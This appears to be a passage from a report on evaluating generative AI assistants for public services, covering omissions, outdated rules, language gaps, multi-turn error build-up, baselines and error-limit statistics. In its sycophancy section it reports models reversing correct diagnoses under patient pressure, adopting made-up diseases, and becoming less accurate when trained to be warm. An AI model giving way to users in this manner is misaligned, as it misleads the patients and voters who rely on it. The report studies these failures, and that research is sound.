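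In August 2023 the team explored whether ChatGPT could answer questions the script did not cover. They told it to draw on the websites of the National Health Service (NHS) and the charity Asthma + Lung UK. Its answers to their test questions read naturally and contained useful information, but sometimes left out things a medical professional would consider important. Advice on an asthma attack was a particular concern. Experts have refined the official wording over time to be clear, short and safe, and emergency guidance and action plans repeat it consistently. A paraphrase can give the main steps correctly but drop a caveat that matters for people on certain medicines.

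Cook and colleagues decided that no patient should see generated answers without expert review. Brisa looked for a match to each question among answers that medical professionals had approved. If it found none, it directed the person to a reputable website and an asthma helpline, while GPT-3.5 drafted an answer that was stored out of the patient's view. An asthma specialist could later correct the draft and add it to the approved answers for the next person who asked the same question.

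Only 12 people used this feature, and they asked 24 questions, some of them serious. One person asked what to do during an asthma attack, and another asked whether it was all right to take more of an inhaler called Fostair. A specialist can review 24 drafts in an afternoon, but a national service might receive thousands of new questions a week. The design also delays help for the first person to ask each question, who may need it urgently.

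The team did not report how often ChatGPT left something out. The models they used are now old, and they told ChatGPT which websites to use instead of giving it the official text. A current model with the right page in its input would probably do better, and it can copy a passage word for word if instructed to. But a summary leaves things out by design, and one that omits a caveat still looks good because caveats are often short, apply to few readers and stand apart from the main steps.

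*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a more recent study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbot models on questions about voting. In June 2026, the researchers asked 15 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, with web search switched on. They had already written a full answer to each question, including deadlines, exceptions and upcoming changes to the law. In English, 71% of the models' answers were accurate and complete. Another 16% were correct at the core but unclear or incomplete, so a voter who followed them might miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. About 12% were outdated or plainly inaccurate.

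How a person phrases a question affects whether the answer mentions an exception. Utah's mail ballots have a space for four digits of identification, but the state will count a ballot without them if it can verify the voter's signature. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked models about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of those explained that a signature could serve instead. A voter who left the space blank and read one of the other five might think the ballot would not be counted. As in the insulin study, where a phrase about a recent dose made unsafe replies rare, the models did best when the question already pointed to the exception.

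The election figures probably overstate the problem nationwide, because ISD chose states with recent rule changes and legal disputes. ISD ran each question once per model and language, and it did not compare the chatbots with election office staff or a scripted assistant, either of which might also leave things out. But omission may outlast other errors as models improve. States United's *AI and Elections* found that chatbots' answers to voters had become more accurate but often remained incomplete, and that the chatbots directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. A newer model can even omit more than the one it replaces. On one software test, GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points below its predecessor because, according to Artificial Analysis, it was more likely to omit key facts.

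Organisations may also cause omissions by steering models towards short answers. ODI, a British research institute, used its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark to test models on questions about government services. The models wrote less and became less accurate when they received examples to follow.

Reviewers who check an answer sentence by sentence against its source can easily miss an omission, since every sentence may pass. They need a list, written beforehand, of what the answer must contain. ISD's researchers made such a list for every question, which takes far more work than looking for false statements.

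### Rules that have changed or do not apply to everyone

Arizona gives voters a few days after an election to sort out a signature that officials cannot match. The limit used to be five business days for elections that include a federal office, but a new law made it five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. For the election on 3 November 2026, that moved the last day from Tuesday 10 November to Sunday 8 November. Every model in ISD's study except Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the old limit, so a voter who trusted one of those five and turned up on Monday would have been too late.

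Models give old rules for at least two reasons. Their training text has had much longer to accumulate descriptions of the old rule than of the new one. Web search can help, but it can also return outdated pages that are still online. De la Fuente and colleagues found that all the models did fairly badly in Arizona, which suggests that up-to-date information was hard to find. In Ohio, the share of complete answers ranged from 83% for the best model to 30% for the worst, so the information was available but some models used it poorly.

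Links to official sources were not a reliable sign of a good answer. The two most accurate models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, differed widely in how much they relied on government websites, which made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and 38% of Gemini's. Having no links was a stronger warning sign. Only about a third of answers without citations were complete, probably because the model had not searched.

A British test also found outdated information in chatbots' answers. The fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Its staff compared the replies with answers they had prepared. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were accurate and that no chatbot repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But the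 chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or failed to account for changes to a policy or figure.

Several of them also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, England charges most adults for prescriptions and the other three nations do not, so "you have to pay" is correct for most people in Britain but wrong for anyone in Cardiff. The most common case tends to dominate the text a model learns from, which may be why it gives the English rule when a user has not said where they live. A scripted assistant can avoid the mistake by asking for the user's location first.

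The consumer group Which? found similar errors about travel. Microsoft's Copilot said that passengers are always entitled to a full refund if a flight is cancelled or delayed, and ChatGPT said that travel insurance is compulsory for visits to Europe's Schengen area. Which? says the insurance requirement applies only to people travelling on a visa, which UK residents do not need. Errors like these are hard to notice because the overly general rule is true for some people, and a search will find pages that seem to confirm it.

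A mistake in the user's message can become a premise of the answer, because the message is part of the model's input. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin describes how Which? asked ChatGPT to suggest investments for "my £25k annual Isa allowance". An Isa is a British tax-free savings account with an annual limit of £20,000. ChatGPT gave advice without correcting the figure, so a person who followed it might have broken the tax rules.

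Models handle some false premises well. When de la Fuente and colleagues wrote questions around false or misleading claims about elections, the six models they tested rejected the claims in 91% of English answers. The models did best with specific claims about past election fraud, probably because journalists and fact-checkers had covered them thoroughly. But five of the six failed to reject a claim about people collecting other voters' ballots in North Carolina. Nobody has written fact-checks about mistakes like a wrong savings limit mentioned in passing in a question about something else.

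### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact asked its questions every day because a chatbot can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. It found clearly inconsistent answers in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. ISD also found models getting a point right in one answer and wrong in another.

Several things can cause this. The model chooses words partly at random, so one different word early in a reply can change the rest. The search component may find different pages from one day to the next. The company that runs the model may also have updated it without the user noticing, or without telling the organisation that built an assistant with it.

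Inconsistent errors are easy to miss in a test. If a model gets a question wrong one time in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of seeing a correct answer. A tester who asks ten times still has a 35% chance of seeing no error, assuming the replies are independent. Users are in a worse position because most ask once and act on the reply. Someone who asks twice and gets two different answers at least learns that one of them may be wrong.

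Language models can also treat people unfairly. If two people in the same circumstances ask a benefits office's language model whether they qualify, it might tell only one of them to apply. A script would give both the same answer, though that answer could be wrong.

### The same question in another language

An assistant can also give worse answers in one language than in another. In ISD's study, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, with GPT-5.5 falling from 89% to 82% and Meta's Muse Spark from 61% to 38%. ISD collected Muse Spark's answers through the consumer chatbot and the other models' answers through APIs, so the two models' scores are not strictly comparable, but each model's English and Spanish scores can be compared.

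About 64% of the drop from English to Spanish came from answers that were unclear or incomplete, although the Spanish answers were as long as the English ones or longer. When asked whether people could vote by mail in a given state, the models gave a complete answer 77% of the time in English and 42% in Spanish. Literal translation also caused confusion, for example between polling places and county election offices. Outdated and inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish.

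Human judgement could have caused part of the difference, since seven analysts had to decide whether each answer was complete. To guard against this, they reviewed the English and Spanish answers side by side for 25 of the questions with the largest gaps.

One likely cause is that models have fewer Spanish sources to draw on. De la Fuente suggested this to the news outlet Factchequeado, according to ISD. The models may also have searched less often in Spanish. Fewer than one in ten Spanish answers without citations were complete, and in the part of the study about false claims, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English answers.

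The gap depends on the task. On the questions about false claims, the models did almost as well in Spanish as in English, rejecting the claims 89% of the time. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at 22 public broadcasters tested four assistants in 14 languages and found that they routinely misrepresented the news in every language. Good results in English therefore don't guarantee good results in Spanish, even when the gap is small on another kind of question.

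An organisation may never notice the difference if its reviewers read only English. The Spanish answers in ISD's study were often correct on the main point, so users had little reason to complain. A scripted assistant avoids this problem if a competent translator has translated its text, because the exceptions then appear in both languages. But it offers nothing in languages the organisation has not paid to translate it into, whereas an LLM will usually attempt an answer.

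## Errors that build up over a conversation

An online form collects the same facts in the same order every time, and it can require each one before the user continues. In a free conversation, people mention facts when they think of them, or never, and they can argue with an answer or change the subject. This allows errors that a test of single questions will miss, because they depend on what was said earlier.

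### Facts the user never mentions

The man whose glucose was 190 did not say how many units of insulin he takes or whether he has had any low readings. The clinic's script would have asked about both. A model can ask too, but nothing forces it to, and it can easily write a fluent reply that assumes he is a typical patient. If his glucose has been dropping at night, that advice could be dangerous even though nothing in it would look false to him.

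An Oxford study of members of the public seeking health advice found that people often leave facts out because they don't know which ones matter. In *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a mid-sized Qwen model that had to answer medical questions without asking any of its own scored 0.91 with full information about the patient and 0.69 with limited information. The model was still often right without the missing facts, so a tester could wrongly conclude that assuming them is harmless.

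Some of the missing facts are not in any document. In *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026), 73 skin cancer patients practised dressing a wound with help from a voice assistant operated by a researcher. Of the 160 questions that needed a reply, 67 (41.9%) could not be answered from the written procedure alone, such as "Is this the tape?" The team then put the same questions to seven LLMs as text. Giving the models the full procedure and a clinical handout cut the average error rate from 68% to 55%, and the best model still made errors on 39% of questions.

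In many of these errors, the model treated something unknown as known. When given the procedure, six of the seven models also became more likely to move the patient to a later step before it was clear that the current one was finished. Telling the models to avoid such mistakes reduced but did not eliminate them. Bali and colleagues also counted unhelpful and badly timed replies in the 39%, so it is not a rate of dangerous advice, and another LLM did most of the grading. A scripted assistant could not have identified the tape either, but it would probably have repeated the instruction or failed in a way the patient could see.

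### The same facts, spread over several messages

Models also do worse when the user supplies every fact but spreads them over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting up tasks that models normally receive whole. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses two to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first message of the split version asks only how long before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages give the other details one by one, and the melting comes last. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will get three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour.

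The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Another LLM simulated the user, and they ran every task ten times in each format, for more than 200,000 conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the details arrived gradually rather than in a single message, and scores fell by 39% on average. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 on maths problems and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that received all the fragments as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

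Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times to separate lost ability from unreliability. They defined a model's aptitude as its 90th percentile score, and its unreliability as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. On the same task, a model's good and bad runs differed by about 50 points on average. The models could usually still do the work, but they did it much less consistently. Turning off the randomness in word choice barely helped, because small differences early in a conversation still led to different outcomes.

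The transcripts suggest several causes. Models answered too early, made assumptions about missing details and then built on their own earlier attempts. They gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between, and their long replies introduced further assumptions. The effect appeared with as few as two messages.

The test was in some ways harsher than real life, because the simulated user gave at most one fact per message and nothing told the model that more was coming. It was easier in that the user never changed their mind and was always ready to supply every fact. In the 2026 version of their paper, Laban and colleagues note that a model got credit for its best attempt at any stage of the conversation, and they expect real losses to be larger. A real user might act on the first answer. But none of the six tasks involved giving advice, so the 39% should not be read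 as a forecast for a tax or health assistant.

Newer models lose less accuracy over a conversation. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python programming, some models lost only 10% to 20%. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss for five models on the same kinds of task, in points out of 100. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. Grok scored highest when it received everything at once but lost more than Luna, so a model's rank on single questions did not predict how much it would lose over a conversation. Stronger models have come out since.

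Retrieval does not stop errors from building up. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, split 750 factual questions into clues and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models, most of them connected to a search component. Answer quality fell by 11.7% on average and unreliability rose by 47%. In some systems, the search failed because fragments such as "it's the one by that director" make poor queries. In others, the search found the right passages but the model failed to combine them. The loss in quality grew to 16.3% when the search used only the latest message instead of the whole conversation. The search method that did best on complete questions lost the most points in conversation, so single-question scores may be a poor basis for choosing one.

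Scores drop similarly when models answer real patients' follow-up questions. On *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a test built from such questions, GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on the first question and 59.0 on later ones. The conversation itself probably causes only part of the drop, because follow-up questions may be harder.

The gap may not be permanent. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small open models to respond to details scattered across messages as they would to a complete request. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This fits the finding that models keep most of their ability over a conversation.

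### Giving way to the user

A script applies the same rule however often the user objects, but language models tend to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. The false claim can be in the user's opening message, as when Which? gave ChatGPT the wrong savings limit, or it can follow a correct answer and cause the model to reverse that answer. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of medical questions, measures the two separately. Single-question tests can detect only the first kind, because a reversal requires a second message from the user.

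In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) used 1,391 medical cases to test whether models change their diagnoses when a patient disagrees. A model read a patient's account of their symptoms and listed its five most likely diagnoses. Another LLM, playing the patient, then insisted for three messages on a particular wrong diagnosis. It added no symptoms or test results, so a doctor would have no medical reason to change the list.

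The nine models ended up putting the patient's diagnosis first in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was a plausible alternative. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, did so in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations about a plausible alternative. Some models adopted diseases that the researchers had made up. Gemma-3-27B did this half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna rarely, and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

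Counting only the cases in which a model adopts the patient's idea understates the problem. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations in which the patient suggested a plausible alternative, usually to something neither side had proposed at the start. When patients voiced mild doubt without naming a disease, the models still changed their leading diagnosis 65% of the time on average. On exam-style cases, the two newest models each lost about 12 points of accuracy after three messages of pressure.

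The simulated patients may have been more stubborn than real ones, and they described their symptoms in unusually clinical language. Manoranjan and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed the results in either direction. GPT-5.6 Luna also changed some diagnoses after a neutral follow-up question, so pressure does not explain all of the changes. Even so, anxious people often ask "are you sure?", and an assistant should be able to handle that question.

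A language model is more likely to accept a wrong idea when the user attributes it to a professional. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then told them that either experienced clinicians or untrained neighbours favoured a wrong diagnosis. On questions from medical licensing exams, average accuracy was 51.5% after the neighbours' opinion and 29.8% after the clinicians'. Some deference is reasonable, since a real clinician may know something the model does not. Outside opinions can also correct a model's mistakes. When the researchers described a panel of five clinicians, accuracy rose with the number who backed the correct diagnosis. But an assistant cannot check whether a doctor said what the user reports, or whether the user understood it.

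Organisations can make sycophancy worse by asking for a friendly assistant. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote chatbot replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model factual questions on subjects including medicine and conspiracy theories.

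| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |

To test whether warmth, rather than the extra training, had reduced accuracy, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models were about as accurate as the originals, and sometimes more accurate. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and maths, except that the smallest did worse on general knowledge. A supplier's benchmark scores would therefore probably not reveal the loss of accuracy.

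Few organisations will retrain a model, but many will write "be warm and supportive" in the system prompt. In the experiment, this had a weaker and less consistent effect than retraining, though it lowered one model's accuracy by as much as 14 points when the user stated a false belief. The experiment tested older models on single questions. The risk may well be greater in a long conversation, where users have more chances to say how they feel and what they believe.

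### Leaving the approved topic

Suppose the clinic has tested its assistant thoroughly on long-acting insulin. The man asks about his dose, then whether he can drink at a wedding on Saturday, and then whether his wife, who takes different tablets, should skip hers that evening. Each question follows naturally from the one before. A scripted assistant would have no intents for the second and third questions, but a language model can answer them, and by the third it is giving advice about a patient and a drug that the clinic never tested it on.

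Developers cannot test every sequence of topics in advance. With only 50 topics, there are 50^5, or more than 300 million, possible sequences of five. A filter that rejects off-topic messages, like the one in Woebot, will catch some changes of subject, but it may need to process the whole conversation. For example, the message "Should she skip hers?" does not show on its own that it is about someone else's medicine.

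Users may also change what they want the assistant to do. Some of the wound-care patients mostly asked about the instructions, while others wanted the assistant to judge whether a dressing was the right size or in the right place. An organisation may approve an assistant to explain a procedure and then find that people use it to check whether they have done the procedure correctly.

Standing instructions such as "discuss only this clinic's insulin leaflets" should limit the drift, but models follow instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that models' accuracy fell by more than 11% when they had a single instruction to follow, and by more than 40% when they had several at once. The test used instructions from users, and models may follow a system prompt more reliably. Repeating the rules can help. In an example from *Drift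 No More?* (2025), a small model gradually began to exceed its word limit, then obeyed it again after a reminder.

The subject of the conversation matters too. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked models' internal activity during simulated conversations. That activity stayed close to the usual assistant pattern in conversations about coding or writing, and moved furthest from it in conversations that resembled therapy or philosophy. Such a shift is not itself a wrong answer, and the models had no system prompt. But someone who asks a benefits office about a missed payment may soon start talking about debt and despair, and testers who ask only about payment dates won't see how the assistant responds to that.

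An earlier change of subject can affect answers even to questions that the organisation has tested. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) found that putting an unrelated question at the start of a conversation raised the hallucination score for later answers from 3.82 to 4.81. The score for correct facts also rose, so the models seem to have made more claims overall, both true and false.

### How the risk adds up

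If each reply has an independent 2% chance of containing a serious error, about 18% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one (1 − 0.98^10), as will about 33% of 20-reply conversations. To keep the risk for a ten-reply conversation down to 2%, the error rate per reply would have to be about 0.2%.

This calculation is a useful warning, but errors in a conversation are not independent. If 2% is the average over all replies, the true share of ten-reply conversations with an error could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. It would be 2% if all the errors fell in the same conversations, for example because the assistant assumed the wrong type of insulin at the start and based every later reply on that assumption. Fewer people would then receive bad advice, but those who did would receive ten wrong replies, with no contradictions from which they might notice the error.

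The 2% may also be too low, because an organisation that measures it on single questions will miss any rise in the error rate as assumptions accumulate. If the rate were 2% for the first reply and rose by one percentage point with each later reply, 49% of ten-reply conversations would contain a serious error. But later messages can also correct mistakes. If the rate stayed at 2% and half of all errors were corrected before the user acted on them, the 18% would fall to about 10%.

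There is evidence that a model's earlier replies can cause it to fail later in a conversation. Li and colleagues took conversations in which a model had failed a task that it could do when given everything at once. They replaced one of its earlier replies with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages the same and had the model continue. For tasks with a clear pass or fail, at least one replacement turned failure into success in 48.4% of the conversations. This figure probably overstates the harm done by earlier replies, because the researchers tried about six replacements per conversation and a rerun sometimes gives a different result even without an edit. The replacements still helped in a smaller comparison with unedited reruns.

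However, erasing everything the model has said is not safe, because later replies depend on some of its earlier work. When Li and colleagues replaced all of the earlier replies, they fixed 303 of 595 failed conversations but caused 195 of 1,329 successful ones to fail.

The best evidence that models correct themselves comes from *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), by the team behind *ROUNDS*. The researchers revealed each case in stages and told the models to wait until they had enough information. Across the models, more than half of the first answers still came within the first two stages, and an early laboratory result was especially likely to prompt one. On the licensing-exam cases, GPT-5-mini got 76.5% of its first answers right and 94.8% of its final answers, almost the same as when it saw the whole case at once. It went from wrong to right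 in 20% of cases and from right to wrong in 1.7%.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover once they go wrong. The tasks may explain the difference. The medical models were choosing from a list of answers that stayed in view, whereas Laban's models often had to revise long text they had written themselves. Each new message in the medical test also added real evidence. In the sycophancy tests, the later messages contained only a wrong opinion and made the answers worse.

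### Asking for what is missing

Conversation also lets an assistant find out what it needs to know. Emma answered a question about an eight-month absence without asking what the person was planning, and an assistant built on a language model could have asked. A good follow-up question can bring out facts that a form's designers never thought to ask for.

Well-chosen questions help. *MedClarify* (2026) describes a system that estimates which question would best narrow down the possible diagnoses, then asks it. On cases with missing facts, the system was more accurate than both a model that answered immediately and one that made up its own follow-up questions. Its accuracy was often close to that of models given complete cases.

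Telling a model to ask questions is much less dependable. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this instruction made diagnoses less accurate. *LexPilot* (2026) tested models on legal consultations with lay people in China and explicitly required the models to ask a clarifying question. In 25.83% of consultations, the best model, Claude Opus 5, failed to ask a relevant question that the client could answer, even with up to two attempts.

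Asking more questions is not enough either. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), models were about half as accurate when they had to interview a simulated patient as when they read the complete record. HuatuoGPT collected more of the available items than Kimi-K2.5 (37% against 14%) but got fewer diagnoses right (36% against 42%). If an organisation already knows which facts are essential, ordinary software can require them before the model answers.

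A clarifying question may also make users less careful. *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people whose assistant asked such questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but spent less time checking the result and were more willing to use it unchanged. When the result contradicted what they wanted, they were more likely to leave the mistake in if the assistant had asked them about that point.

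## Setting the standard the new assistant must meet

A team that has spent a year building an assistant will be tempted to accept whatever score the assistant gets. An organisation can guard against this by writing down, before the work starts, how often the assistant may be wrong and which mistakes it must almost never make. The organisation needs to know how good its present service is to set those limits sensibly.

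### What the current service gets right

The baseline is the measured performance of the service the assistant would replace, including its human staff. Many organisations don't have one. When TIGTA audited the IRS chatbot, the IRS had no performance measures of its own to compare with the failures the auditors found. An internal IRS document linked a fall in phone calls to automated chatbots, but the agency had done no analysis to support the claim.

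The IRS kept statistics on live chats between taxpayers and employees, but they were unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, though the system allows only three. Employees could also mark a chat as resolved after only referring the taxpayer to another part of the IRS, so even an accurate count of resolved chats would not measure how many taxpayers got a correct answer.

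A better way to measure a baseline is to ask questions with known answers, as a mystery shopper would. In early 2025, auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration posed as taxpayers on 91 unannounced visits to IRS walk-in offices, asking one of three tax questions each time. They did not get full assistance on 30 visits (33%), according to *Limited Testing Showed That Taxpayer Assistance Centers Did Not Always Provide Accurate Guidance* (2026).

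That 33% is easy to mistake for an error rate. It combines 19 visits on which an employee gave a wrong or incomplete answer in a brief exchange, nine on which a security guard refused entry and two on which the office was unexpectedly closed. On the other 61 visits, employees gave full assistance, and 28 of their answers (46%) were wrong. The same visits therefore produce several possible baselines:

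| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Visits without full assistance | 30 of 91 (33%) |
| Wrong answers when employees gave full assistance | 28 of 61 (46%) |
| Wrong or incomplete answers whenever an employee answered | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Visits that ended without a correct answer | 58 of 91 (64%) |

The third row is the fairest comparison for a chatbot's accuracy, and the fourth is better for judging the whole service, since a chatbot has no guard or closing time. These figures don't describe the IRS in general, because the auditors chose offices near where they worked and one of the three questions accounted for 20 of the 28 wrong answers. That question was whether someone could get back their share of a joint refund that the IRS would otherwise put towards a spouse's old tax debt.

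The IRS already requires these employees to use a scripted tool that asks set questions and then gives an answer. TIGTA treated the tool's answers as correct and saw that employees did not always use it. Some of the 46% may therefore come from employees not using the tool, and getting them to use it could be cheaper and safer than buying a language model.

The mix of questions matters just as much. For the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), auditors called the Canada Revenue Agency 167 times with general questions. Agents correctly answered 17% of the questions about individual taxes, 54% of those about business taxes and 56% of those about benefits. The agency replied in its *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025) that about 80% of calls concern a particular taxpayer's file and that its staff handled those with 94% accuracy. It also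 called the audit's sample small.

Both figures can be right. If agents are 94% accurate on 80% of calls and 17% accurate on the rest, their overall accuracy is about 79%. But a public chatbot that cannot open anyone's file will receive only the general questions, so 79% would be the wrong baseline for it. 17% might also be the wrong baseline. In recordings of real calls, the auditors found that agents had answered 50% of general questions about individual taxes accurately, which suggests that the auditors' questions were harder than usual. An organisation should therefore take its test questions from those people actually ask.

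The same people should also grade both the old service and the new one. Otherwise, the assistant could look worse than staff just because its graders were stricter. In a sample of business-tax calls, the Canadian agency's own evaluators had rated every call accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 90% of them accurate and only 50% complete.

A baseline drawn from only a few questions can be worse than no baseline if people believe it. The auditors put six questions to the agency's scripted chatbot, Charlie, and to public AI tools. Charlie got two right and the AI tools got five. Charlie's result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 4% to 78%, and the AI tools' result with anything from 36% to nearly 100%. An organisation could not responsibly choose a system on that evidence.

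### Weighing silent errors against visible failures

An assistant that answers more questions has more chances to be wrong, so comparing error rates alone is misleading. Suppose people ask N questions. The assistant's coverage, c, is the share that it answers at all, e is the share of its answers that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong answers that users notice. Then:

- silent errors = N × c × e × (1 − d)
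- visible failures = N × (1 − c) + N × c × e × d

Here is an invented case with 1,000 questions.

| | Scripted | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (c) | 60% | 97% |
| Error rate (e) | 3% | 8% |
| Share of errors noticed (d) | 50% | 20% |
| Silent errors | 9 | 62 |
| Visible failures | 409 | 46 |

The script answers 600 questions and gets 18 wrong. Users notice nine of those errors and the 400 questions it cannot answer, which makes 409 visible failures. Switching to the generative assistant removes about 363 visible failures and adds about 53 silent errors, which users don't notice. Since 363 ÷ 53 is about 6.8, the switch reduces total harm only if a silent error does less than about 6.8 times as much harm as a visible failure.

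An error the user doesn't notice probably does less harm than a visible failure when the question is about opening hours, but almost certainly does more when it is about insulin. After a visible failure, the patient calls his clinic, whereas an unnoticed error might put him in hospital.

The 6.8 depends heavily on the inputs, so an organisation should vary them before relying on it. It can check one input, e, against a real service. Canada.ca (2025), the Canadian government's website, reports that its generative assistant was 96.7% accurate in the latest of three trials, which would put e at 3.3%. However, experts had evaluated only 30% of the questions across all three trials.

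| Change to the invented case | Silent errors (scripted, generative) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 62 | 6.8 |
| Generative error rate is 3.3% | 9, 26 | 22 |
| Users notice half of the generative errors | 9, 39 | 11 |
| Script covers 85% of questions | 13, 62 | 2.4 |
| Generative assistant declines more often: coverage 80%, error rate 3% | 9, 19 | 20 |

With a higher ratio, switching can be worthwhile even when silent errors are quite harmful. The 2.4 reflects how little an organisation has to gain when its script already covers most questions. The change in the last row strengthens the case for switching almost as much as the better model in the second row does, and it requires only that the assistant decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong. Organisations know least about d. They can measure e by checking answers, but to learn d they have to find out what users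 believed.

The formula also ignores the many people who will ask staff for help after a visible failure. Suppose half of those with a visible failure reach an employee, 46% of employees' answers are wrong, as in TIGTA's assisted visits, and nobody notices the errors. The script's 409 visible failures then lead to about 94 wrong answers from employees, which brings its silent errors to 103. The generative assistant's 46 visible failures lead to about 10, which brings its total to 73. On these assumptions, switching reduces silent errors as well as visible failures.

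The result reverses if staff are wrong less than about 29% of the time. Two organisations could therefore replace the same script with the same assistant and get opposite results, because one's staff make fewer errors.

### Grading errors by severity

So far, a wrong opening time and a wrong insulin dose each count as one silent error. To tell them apart, an organisation needs severity grades based on what could happen to someone who acts on the answer. TIGTA lists several consequences of wrong tax advice, including a notice for underpaid tax, a smaller refund than the person could have had and a later examination of their return. A simple scale might look like this, with invented weights that express each error's harm in visible failures:

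| Grade | Likely cost to the user | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Time or inconvenience | A trip to the wrong office | 2 |
| Serious | Money or a setback that can be put right | A smaller refund than was due | 10 |
| Grave | Severe or irreversible harm | A dangerous drop in blood sugar | 200 |

Suppose the script's nine silent errors are six minor and three serious, with a total weight of 42. If the generative assistant's 62 silent errors are 46 minor and 16 serious, their total weight is 252. The switch then adds 210 units of harm and removes 363 visible failures, so it is worthwhile. But if just one of the 46 minor errors is grave instead, the total rises to 450. The switch then adds 408 units of harm, which outweighs the visible failures it removes.

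One answer in a thousand can therefore decide the outcome, and the average error rate doesn't show this. People who know the consequences, such as clinicians or benefits caseworkers, should set the weight for each kind of error before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, it would be easy to adjust a weight until the preferred system won. If they can't agree whether a grave error is 50 or 500 times as bad as a visible failure, the organisation can run the calculation with both figures and see whether the result changes.

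Some people will object to any attempt to weigh a hospital admission against a few hundred unanswered questions. They may prefer to set a separate limit on grave errors. The organisation would then have to show that the assistant stays under that limit.

### How many clean tests a limit takes

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 has a grave error, an organisation needs about 3,000 independent tests with no grave errors. If an assistant fails each test with probability p, its chance of passing all n tests is (1 − p)^n. For a small p, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit for the true failure rate is about 3/n.

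Statisticians call this the rule of three. The mathematics goes back to 1934, according to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the rule when a side effect has not appeared in any trial. The usual margin-of-error formula is useless here because it gives a margin of zero when there are no failures. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against that kind of formula for any test with fewer than a few hundred items.

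*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, recommends checking any claim of zero events by asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long. The thoroughness of the search can affect how low an error rate the tests establish. If graders catch only half of an assistant's grave errors, finding none in 3,000 tests shows only that the true rate is below about one in 500.

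A good assistant can also fail such a strict test. One with a true rate of one in 2,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure. The organisation can allow for this by running more tests and permitting a few failures:

| Failures permitted | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,760 |

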